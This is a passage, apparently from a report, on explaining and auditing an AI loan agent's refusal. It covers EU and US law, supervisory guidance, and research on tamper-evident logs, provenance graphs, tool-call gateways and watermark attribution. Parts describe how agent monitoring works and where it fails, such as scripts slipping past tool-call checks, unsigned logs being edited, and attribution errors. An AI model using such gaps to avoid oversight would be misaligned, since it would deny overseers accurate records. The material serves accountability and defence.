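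In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of digital reforms. The proposal keeps the phrase "solely automated", so the argument about the 40 seconds would still apply.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, except when the purpose is to detect fraud.

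The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before those duties would have begun to apply. For the systems in Annex III, they now begin on 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review names credit assessment among the affected uses. High-risk AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The articles that matter most for explanations are these:

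| Article | Who must do what | Date for a new loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | The provider gives the deployer the information it needs to interpret the system's output and logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
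| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent people with authority to oversee the system, keeps its own logs for at least six months and tells people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026, but see below |

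Companies owe most of these duties to each other or to regulators, and the applicant cannot enforce them by asking for an explanation. But the duties determine whether anyone will be able to explain the refusal. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It does not require a record of the agent's reasons, nor does it expressly require one of every prompt. A provider could arguably comply with a log showing that the agent requested approval at 10:14 and received it 40 seconds later, even if the log omitted the text the employee saw. That log would not contain enough information for the functional explanation in the loan example.

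Article 13 requires more than an account of individual runs. The provider must describe the system's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The provider of a loan agent can meet much of this requirement with functional evidence, such as test results for different groups of applicants. Under Article 14, people who oversee a system should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what software suggests. A screen that shows only "Refuse" and an approval button would be hard to defend under that article.

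Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of ..." in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision). The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

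A functional explanation fits this wording closely. The system's role was to gather the records, compare the score with the policy, propose a refusal and send it after approval. The main elements of the decision were the score and the policy's minimum, and perhaps the missing income records. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the bank would owe this explanation even if its employee had studied the file for an hour.

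The date from which she can rely on it is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, shows no special date for Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. Read on its own, the right to an explanation therefore applies well before the duty to keep the logs an explanation would draw on.

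The bank could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. It could also rely on Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote. For high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date, that paragraph applies the Act to operators only if the systems undergo significant changes in design from that date on. The exemption refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, apart from the banned practices, so it appears to cover Article 86 too.

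The second argument seems stronger because it relies on an explicit exemption. The first would make Parliament's decision to leave Article 86 out of the postponement pointless, although legislators sometimes overlook a cross-reference. An applicant who received her refusal in the autumn of 2026 could invoke Article 86, but she could not be sure of winning.

The exemption may also last a long time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it depends on when the first unit of a system reached the market. The Omnibus extends it to later units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. This rule suits a medical scanner better than an agent, whose operator may change its model, instructions and tools several times a year. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant design change, but rewording one instruction probably would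 not. Even with the exemption, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a loan applicant may not need it. The GDPR already provides that right for solely automated decisions. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for most consumer loans. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, and for a review of the decision. The consumer keeps these rights even if a person seriously considers the decision before approving it. Article 86 will matter more to people such as job applicants, if an employer uses an agent to rank candidates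 and a manager then makes a real choice among them.

Regulators can demand a different kind of explanation. The Omnibus lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. During an inspection, its officials can also question staff and record their answers. These powers cover the systems that the AI Office supervises, and national authorities handle many of the others. Companies that give the Office incorrect or misleading information face fines, so they have good reason to test a functional explanation before submitting it.

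### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or an agent made the decision, and it still applies if a person approved that decision.

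Under the regulation, a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on its credit scoring system. The sentence "your score was below our policy's minimum of 600" comes close to doing both. It might help an applicant in the EU, where a court can accept a counterfactual as an explanation, but in the United States it would probably be insufficient on its own. The applicant there needs to know what lowered her score, such as late payments or high credit card balances.

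The bank may not have that information in its trace. At step 1 the agent fetched a credit score of 588. Credit agencies normally supply a score together with the main factors that lowered it, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on the score to give the applicant both. If the agent's tool returned only the score, the trace could record everything the agent received and still lack the factors the bank must disclose. The tool's designer has to account for this before the bank refuses its first applicant.

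The official interpretation of Regulation B also restricts selective explanations. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the missing income records contributed to the refusal, the bank must state in the notice that it could not verify her income. If her postcode was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even though this might expose the bank to a discrimination claim. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

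A functional explanation can therefore satisfy Regulation B, and a mechanistic one would go beyond what it requires. Accurate reasons are harder to give for an agent's decision than for a traditional scorecard's, where the lender can calculate which factors lost the applicant the most points. With an agent, the lender has to infer the principal reasons from tests, or arrange the process so that ordinary code applies the decisive rules.

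In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders may not just tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason is something else. It is uncertain how much weight the circulars still carry, since the bureau has changed course on much of its earlier guidance and withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. Even without them, a lender that could not say why its agent had refused someone would breach the regulation itself.

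### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors treat explanation as a way to control risk. They want to know whether the bank understands the systems it relies on well enough to notice when they go wrong. Supervisors have no obligation to the individual applicant, and they have limited interest in whether she receives a letter that explains the decision well.

Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI and machine-learning models as well as traditional statistical ones. Institutions must know which models they use, rate the risk of each, and review, document and monitor it from development to retirement, with more rigour where the risk is higher. An agent that refuses loans would call for more evidence than one that sorts incoming mail.

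In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the pattern for this kind of supervision with guidance issued in 2011. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit scorecard clearly meets that definition. The loan agent fits it less well because it reads documents, calls tools and sends letters, though it may call models that do fit. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people independent enough to question the model's developers.

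Part of that analysis concerned whether the model's design was sound, which a bank can hardly assess for a language model that another company hosts. The 2011 guidance already addressed a similar problem, because vendors of ordinary models often kept their code secret. It advised banks to rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the output. Both are functional tests, like the reruns that could distinguish the score rule from the postcode rule.

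A functional explanation of one refusal would add little to such a review. The supervisor would want to see how the agent behaved over thousands of applications, what changed when the bank replaced the model, and who had approved the replacement. The bank could build this evidence from the same traces if it had recorded which versions of the model, instructions and policy were in use for each application.

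### Guidance written for agents

Few of these rules mention agents, and the Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in its codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Data protection authorities have begun to provide more detail. In February 2026, Spain's authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a 71-page guide for organisations that process personal data with agents. It creates no new obligations. According to the guide, an agent is a means of carrying out processing for which the organisation remains responsible, and knowing the technology only as a user is not enough.

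The AEPD lists explainability among its measures for continuous assessment of an agent, alongside metrics and repeated tests. It envisages audits of both the model and the way several agents work together. Audits can use "white box" tests, in which auditors examine the system's inner workings, or "black box" tests, in which they compare inputs with outputs. Auditing the agents together matters because a chain of agents may behave unreasonably even when each agent in it behaves reasonably. If one agent summarised the loan application and another decided on the basis of that summary, the bank would have to check whether the summary had left out a second income.

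The guide lists non-repeatable behaviour as a vulnerability of agents and recommends traceability and mechanisms for repeatability. The bank's reruns with a changed score would be more informative if the agent's behaviour were repeatable.

The AEPD warns against automation bias and against shifting all responsibility onto the human supervisor. It recommends checkpoints for human intervention, mandatory supervision of higher-impact tools, routes for escalating a case and the "four eyes" principle, under which a second person must agree. It also wants organisations to consider whether they can reverse an agent's actions. The bank's agent broadly follows the guide by having a checkpoint before it sends a refusal. But unless the employee at that checkpoint has the information and authority to do something other than approve, the bank is only shifting the blame onto her.

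Britain's ICO published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance, but its basic position is the same as Spain's. An organisation remains responsible for the personal data its agents process, however much autonomy they have. A bank therefore cannot just tell an applicant that its agent chose the wrong tool.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also from January 2026, is voluntary and looks at agents more broadly than data protection law does. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, and to define when a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to undo. It also advises them to check over time whether this oversight still works. The bank could, for example, add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many its employees catch.

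All of this guidance is based on a functional approach, since it concerns goals, permissions, actions and responsibility. Only the white-box tests involve looking inside the model.

### Full records and data minimisation

A bank that wants to explain every decision has reason to record everything the agent reads and does, but Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and requires organisations to delete or anonymise it once they no longer need it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. It requires companies to keep logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise.

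The conflict is sharper for agents than for scorecards. A scorecard might need a dozen figures about the applicant, while the agent reads her whole application, which may mention an illness or a divorce, and income records that may name her employer and her husband. The harness resends the accumulated prompt to the model in every round, so a log that stored each complete prompt would hold many copies of the same details. The agent's memory may also keep some of these details for later cases.

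The AEPD treats excessive retention as a separate threat. Its countermeasures include strict retention periods, separate compartments for different parts of an agent's memory, and a policy of not logging certain data. In the loan example, the bank would keep the score, the version of the policy, the error message and details of the approval, and would leave out or mask the account of the divorce. But the bank has to choose what to log before anyone has challenged the loan decision. If the applicant later suspects that the agent held her divorce against her, the masked log will not show what the agent read.

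Replacing data with a reference to where it is stored has a similar weakness. The bank could log that the agent consulted the applicant's credit file without copying the score. But if the agency updated the file a week later, nobody could confirm from the log that the agent had seen a score of 588. A sensible compromise is to keep the exact values that affected the outcome, restrict access to the rest and delete it sooner.

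How long lenders must keep records also depends on the country. In the US, Regulation B requires them to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after they notify her of the decision. The AI Act's minimum is six months. An EU bank that deletes its logs at that point may meet the minimum but be unable to answer a complaint in the seventh month. It can justify a longer period under the GDPR if it needs the records to defend itself against legal claims, but it has to give that reason and set a limit.

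Full logs can also help the applicant, because Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which can include data about her in the agent's trace. The bank may have to remove other people's details first. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company that wants to withhold information about the decision's logic because it contains other people's data or trade secrets must submit that information to the authority or a court.

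To find out whether the postcode rule works as a stand-in for ethnicity, the bank would need to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The Omnibus added a narrow exception that allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or similar harm. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, share it with no one else, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The exception does not require deployers to run such tests, so a bank can choose not to collect the data and not find out whether its agent uses the postcode rule. The GDPR still requires the bank to explain the procedure that the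 agent actually applied.

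## What has to be recorded: designs and engineering tests

To explain the procedure that its agent actually applied, the bank needs records that are still usable months after the refusal and that other people have reason to believe. The legal duties to keep logs do not specify most of what an entry must contain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with what an auditor should be able to conclude, then works out which records the auditor would need.

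Nian and colleagues give the example of an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company must find out what happened, whether a rule was broken, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account unless it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to answer these questions.

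### The verdict and its five conditions

In their framework, an audit ends in a verdict with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under examination and $c$ is its context. The finding $\nu$ is either "comply" or "violate", $r$ is the responsible party or chain of parties, and $\sigma$ is the record's protection against alteration. In the loan case, an auditor might examine the action of sending the refusal. The context would include the failed income query and the approval, and the rule might be that an employee must approve every refusal.

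Each part of the verdict depends on a condition that the record has to meet. Nian and colleagues propose two measures for each condition:

| Condition | Question for the auditor | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
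| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of the run's phases that the record shows. *Gap burden*: number of steps, or length of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle. *Audit detection latency*: time between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
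| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. *Attribution chain depth*: average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | *Integrity strength*: a scale from 0 to 3. *Verification cost*: time needed to check the record |

The measures come in pairs because a serious gap can go unnoticed with only one. A log that lists every tool call but omits the arguments and results has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. A record that shows nine of a run's ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden shows which.

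A run counts as auditable if its record reaches a chosen threshold on seven of the ten measures. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, don't count because they describe how quick or deep an audit is or how much work it takes, rather than whether one is possible. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on the thresholds, so the bank would have to decide whether 95% coverage is enough.

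### One missing field

Suppose the bank's log contains five of the loan agent's six actions, an action coverage rate of 5/6, or about 83%. The failed income query is missing because the logging code writes an entry only when a tool call succeeds. Nian and colleagues find that agent records often omit errors, retries and approvals.

Suppose also that an auditor needs four fields for each action: the arguments, the result, the time and the version of the lending policy that applied. Every entry has the first three, but none has the policy version. The record fidelity is the average over the five entries:

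$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}\right) = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%$$

Suppose the bank issued a new lending policy on the morning of the refusal. Both the old and new versions set the minimum score at 600, but the new one allows exceptions for long-standing customers. The bank's rules require the agent to apply the version in force at the time. The log shows only that the agent retrieved a policy with a minimum of 600, so the auditor can't determine whether it used the right one.

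Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let $\pi$ be a rule, $F_\pi$ the set of fields needed to decide whether a run complied with it, and $S_\pi$ the steps whose entries could supply those fields. If some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from the record of every step in $S_\pi$, then

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the record and $\bot$ means "undecidable". The proof takes a few lines: a decision requires every field in $F_\pi$ to appear somewhere among the relevant entries, and one of them doesn't.

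They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it matters to anyone who designs a log. If the bank logged a million more events in the same format, the auditor would still not know which policy the agent had applied. The gap also affects every other rule that depends on the version, such as one requiring that two people who apply on the same day face the same policy.

The proposition applies only if the field is missing from *every* relevant entry, so recording it in one entry can be enough. The auditor could decide the matter if only the entry for step 2, where the agent retrieved the policy, included the version. If that entry held the policy's full text instead, she could identify the version by comparing the text with the bank's archive.

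The auditor can still use the times and results in the log to confirm that an employee approved the refusal before the letter went out, and that the score was below the minimum the agent retrieved. If the only rules are these two and the version rule, the decidability rate is 2/3.

A missing event can be more misleading than a missing field. Suppose another rule requires the agent to query the income records before it proposes a refusal. The agent did so, but the query failed, so the log omits it. An auditor who assumed the log was complete would wrongly conclude that the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure of phases, which cannot distinguish a phase that did not happen from one that went unrecorded. They suggest that explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might solve this.

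The coverage rate is hard to measure for the same reason. Calculating it requires knowing that the agent took six actions, when its log holds only five. The bank could find the missing query in the logs of its income database.

The scores also depend on how the bank divides a run into phases. If steps 0 to 3 form one phase called "gathering information", the log covers all three phases of the run despite the missing query. If the failed query counts as a separate error phase, the log covers three of four phases, with a gap burden of one step. Two banks could therefore report different coverage for identical logs.

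The framework covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check against recorded fields, such as a rule that an employee must approve every refusal. It does not cover a rule that the letter must not disclose information that could identify another customer, because someone has to judge what the words reveal.

### How hashes and signatures protect a record

A log is weak evidence if the bank's staff could have edited it after the applicant complained. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such edits from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a chain of hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

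A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the two pieces of text are joined. For a complete log of the loan run, it works as follows:

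1. The logging software hashes the entry for step 0, together with a fixed starting value, and stores the result as $h_0$.
2. It joins $h_0$ to the entry for step 1, which contains the score of 588, and hashes the two together to get $h_1$.
3. It continues in this way to $h_5$, which depends on all six entries.
4. Someone later changes the length of the approval from 40 seconds to four minutes.
5. An auditor recalculates the chain from the start. Her value for $h_4$ differs from the stored one, so she knows that somebody has changed that entry or its hash.

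A person who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate $h_4$ and $h_5$ so that everything matches. To make this harder, the logging software signs $h_5$ with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key cannot sign the new $h_5$. But if the bank holds the private key, it could rewrite the log and sign the new $h_5$ itself. An applicant who distrusts the bank is better protected if an outside body received the signed hash on the day of the refusal.

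The protection starts only when the software creates the hash or signature. If the bank signs its January logs in June, the signature is evidence that nobody has changed them since June, but someone could have altered them before then.

Even an unbroken chain does not show that the entries are true or complete. If the credit agency sent another person's score, the chain still preserves the wrong score of 588. If the software never logged the income query, the five remaining entries form a valid chain without it. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) therefore separates five claims: that a file is unaltered, that it existed at a certain time, that it came from a certain source, that somebody approved it, and that the system captured what it should have. No part of the model establishes that the content is correct. A signed approval in the loan case would show only that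 somebody used the employee's account to approve the refusal.

Some events are missing from the log because they never pass the point where the software records them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks on tool calls may miss some of the ways an agent can act. For example, if the loan agent could run scripts, a script might query the income database itself, and the log of tool calls would show only that the agent had run a script. Confining the agent's processes so that every file or network access passes through a monitored boundary would catch more of these events.

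Few systems seem to protect their records in this way. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they compared. Commercial software is beginning to offer this protection. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It claims that the layer keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call.

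Hashes can also reduce the amount of personal data in a log. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a complete raw transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe". Its design instead records reason codes, a limited set of identifiers and hashes. The bank could, for instance, store a hash of the applicant's income statement and use it later to show that the statement it produces is the one the agent read. This works only while the bank still has the statement, because nobody can reconstruct the text from its hash.

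Hashing alone does not hide short values. Credit scores typically lie between 300 and 850, so anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matched the recorded hash. To prevent this, the bank would have to add a secret random value to the score before hashing it.

Each of these choices costs money. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, count creating and storing decision logs among the costs of explanation, and argue that explanations are worthwhile for society only if their benefits exceed their total cost. For a loan refusal, a few more fields per log entry are probably easy to justify, but storing every prompt in full is harder because of privacy and cost.

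### From a list of events to a provenance graph

If every developer invented their own log format, an auditor would have to learn a new one for each agent. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, provides a shared format in which a run is a *trace* made up of *spans*. A span records one operation, with its start and end, and can contain other spans. The loan application would be one long span containing a shorter span for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the details recorded for these calls, so that different monitoring tools can read the same trace.

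The nesting shows which operation started which, and the times show their order, but neither shows what the agent relied on. For example, the agent read the lending policy just before its income query failed, but the policy did not cause the failure.

A provenance graph records such relations explicitly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph with two kinds of node. *Evidence units* have content, such as a document or a score, while *execution units* are events, such as a tool call. Nine types of edge connect the nodes, and some of these types come from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 general standard for describing where data came from.

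The types differ in what it takes to establish them. *Use*, *generate* and *update* describe how steps read, produce and replace pieces of information, and software can usually log them directly. *Derive* means that one piece of content is a transformation of another, as a summary is of a document. *Support*, *contradict* and *invalidate* require somebody to compare contents. *Trigger* and *depend-on* are causal, and except where the harness starts a step automatically in response to an event, establishing them takes an experiment. Part of the graph for the loan refusal could look like this:

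| Edge | Type | How the bank can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The credit query produced the score of 588 | Generate | From the log |
| The step that proposed a refusal had the score in its prompt | Use | From the log |
| The same step had the applicant's address in its prompt | Use | From the log |
| The scores of 588 and 600 justify the claim "below the minimum" | Support | By comparing the contents |
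| The proposal depended on the score | Depend-on | By rerunning the step with a different score |
| The proposal depended on the address | Depend-on | By rerunning the step with a different address |

A graph built from the log alone gives the score and the address the same kind of edge, so it fits both the score rule and the postcode rule. Wang and colleagues distinguish support from dependence because information can influence a decision without justifying it.

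Wang and colleagues also label each edge by its origin. *Instrumented* edges come from the software that ran the agent, *inferred* edges come from a later judgment by a person or a model, and *declared* edges come from the agent's own statements. If the agent wrote that it refused because of the score, that would be a declared edge, which they regard as the weakest kind. If a bank drew all three kinds the same way, its graph would look more certain than it is.

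Research on these graphs is young. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 17 preprints that had not been peer reviewed, and found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance. They identified the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

### Identity and delegation across several agents

Suppose a bank divides a loan application among several agents. An intake agent summarises the application and passes it to a decision agent, which fetches the credit score. The chain of responsibility for fetching the score runs from the decision agent to the intake agent and then to the employee who opened the case. If the log includes only the decision agent, it contains one of the three links. Attribution completeness counts only full chains, so this partial chain is excluded.

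One way to record more of the chain is to send every tool call through a gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that asks a separate policy engine for a ruling on each call. The request identifies the agent and user and includes the tool, its arguments and session details. The gateway logs the call and the ruling under an identifier that links them to the rest of the run. It also stores a hash of each tool's description when the operator approves the tool. This helps with explanation because the description is part of the prompt. If a supplier rewrote the credit tool's description, the agent might start to use the tool differently, and the changed hash would show when to look for a change in behaviour.

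Knowing which agent made a call doesn't tell you who authorised it. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed signed delegation tokens, which are digital statements of who gave an agent authority and for what. Nian and colleagues point out that the tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

Responsibility for an outcome also involves a causal claim. Suppose the intake agent's summary left out the applicant's second income. The tokens would show that the agent was allowed to write the summary, and the gateway's log might contain the summary itself. To find out whether the omission caused the denial, the bank would have to rerun the decision with a corrected summary. Wang and colleagues therefore classify claims of responsibility as inferred, however complete the log is.

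The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different companies. If a broker's agent prepared the application, the bank would hold one part of the trace and the broker the other. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how such parties could reach a joint verdict when none has the whole record.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

An applicant or auditor cannot be expected to search through a graph with hundreds of nodes. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a *Minimal Explanation Packet*, which contains the explanation itself (the "artifact"), the evidence linked to it, and the results of tests on the explanation ("verification signals"). The tests can include replaying the run to see whether the agent behaves the same way, checking that recorded facts stay consistent from step to step, and flagging steps that broke a rule.

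For the loan refusal, the artifact would be the short functional explanation, and the evidence would be the log entries for the score, the policy, the failed query and the approval. The verification signals might show that the agent proposed a refusal in 19 of 20 replays, but in only 3 of 20 with a score of 640. From these invented figures, a reader could see that the score made a large difference, which she couldn't learn from just the explanation and some log entries consistent with it.

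Raza and colleagues describe a fuller packet. It contains a summary of the agent's plan with the alternatives it rejected, references to the documents it retrieved, and the inputs, outputs and errors of its tool calls. It also includes any safeguards the agent triggered, measured differences between groups, timestamped signatures, and estimates of energy use. When several agents work together, linking their packets can create a record of the whole team's work.

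Raza and colleagues also want the packet to act as a gate. Before the system releases a decision, a program assembles the packet and checks that it has a signature, that its hashes match the trace, that the agent's plan agrees sufficiently with the recorded actions, and that the gap between groups is small enough. If any check fails, the program alerts a person and reverses the action. For the loan agent, the gate would have to come before step 5, because the bank cannot take back a letter once it is sent.

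An agent that used the postcode rule could pass the first three checks, because it would have planned to fetch the score, read the policy and propose a refusal, and then done so. Only the check on group differences might catch it. The list of rejected alternatives also needs care, because it is a self-report if the agent supplies it. The packet is still a design, and Raza and colleagues present no deployed system or user study showing that it improves anyone's understanding.

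*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* applies a similar idea to each action. The agent submits an explanation with its tool call, and a server checks its claims against facts from trusted sources, such as the policy and the tool's description, before choosing how to proceed. This would stop a refusal that cited a score of 558 when the recorded score was 588. But the server could approve the explanation "the score is below 600" whether the agent used the score rule or the postcode rule.

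### Three tests of the engineering

Nian and colleagues support their case with three separate studies, which cover the time before, during and after an agent's run. All three rely on tools that members of the same research group built, and the group acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the case. None of the studies included a full audit of a single system, from its records to a verdict.

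The group ran a scanner called Agent Audit on six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner examines code without running it and looks for problems such as places where unchecked text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, like a system command. It reported 617 security findings, rated 269 of them critical, and put 134 in its highest tier of confidence. Tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64% of all findings.

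In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested the scanner on 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. The scanner covers mainly Python and does not follow data from one function into another. The group also wrote the benchmark, and results on large projects can be very different. Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and got 680 raw findings. An automatic filter classed 615 of these as probable false positives, many of them privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose. Nian and colleagues describe 31 of the other 65 as confirmed.

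They give no comparable count of confirmed problems among the 617. *AgentLens* (2026), a later paper on security audits, points out that a weakness in the code may be impossible to trigger in a real run. It reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, another agent project.

Even a confirmed vulnerability is only indirect evidence about records. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands may be able to edit an unprotected log. But an agent's security does not determine whether it keeps detailed logs. The scan did not count how many of the six projects record approvals, errors or policy versions, which would have been more direct evidence.

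**Checking and recording each call.** Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built AEGIS, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It searches the call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool, the arguments, the output, the time and its own decision, and protects the records with a hash chain and signatures, which is level 3 on the scale.

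Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Since a language model often takes one to thirty seconds to respond, an applicant would not notice a delay of about 50 milliseconds over the loan agent's six actions. These times exclude time spent waiting for a person to review a call.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The group had selected the attacks, so the perfect score may not hold against attackers who know how Aegis works. If the false alarm rate held at a bank that handled 10,000 loan applications with six calls each, staff would also have to deal with about 720 false alarms, which could become a burden.

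The speed of Aegis is good evidence that delay is no excuse for leaving tool calls unrecorded. However, Aegis records only its own decision about whether to allow a call. For the loan refusal, the bank could see that the letter was allowed because an employee had approved it, but not why the model had proposed a refusal. Aegis also identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than it identifies whoever delegated the task to that agent.

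**Recovery without logs.** An agent's text often ends up in an email or report without any record of the run. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still tell which agent had written which part. Their method works like a watermark, giving each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of tokens. An auditor with a register of all the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each passage against each key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

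In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Existing watermarks adapted to the task assigned 74% to 84% correctly, and two language models given only the text assigned less than a third correctly.

A harder test used transcripts of failed runs in which human annotators had marked the agent responsible for the failure. Standard procedures for identifying that agent were right in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcripts included the agents' names, but in at most 4% when the names were removed. Using the watermark to restore the names raised accuracy to between 21% and 24%, so an auditor who relied on the result would still blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

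The method cannot help with text that agents produced before they were given keys. It also assumes that agents cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the tests did not include attempts to remove or forge it. A bank that uses a hosted model would need the model developer's help, because the method alters the probabilities used to choose the model's tokens. In the loan case, the method might show which agent wrote the refusal letter, but it could not recover the failed income query, which left no words in the letter.

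### A perfect score and an unexplained refusal

None of the three studies explained a decision or compared an explanation with what had caused the decision. The framework does not require this either. Suppose the bank repaired its log to include all six actions and every field, with a signature and a full chain of responsibility. The auditor could then check every structural rule and find that the refusal complied with the policy, but she would still not know whether the agent had acted on the score or the postcode.

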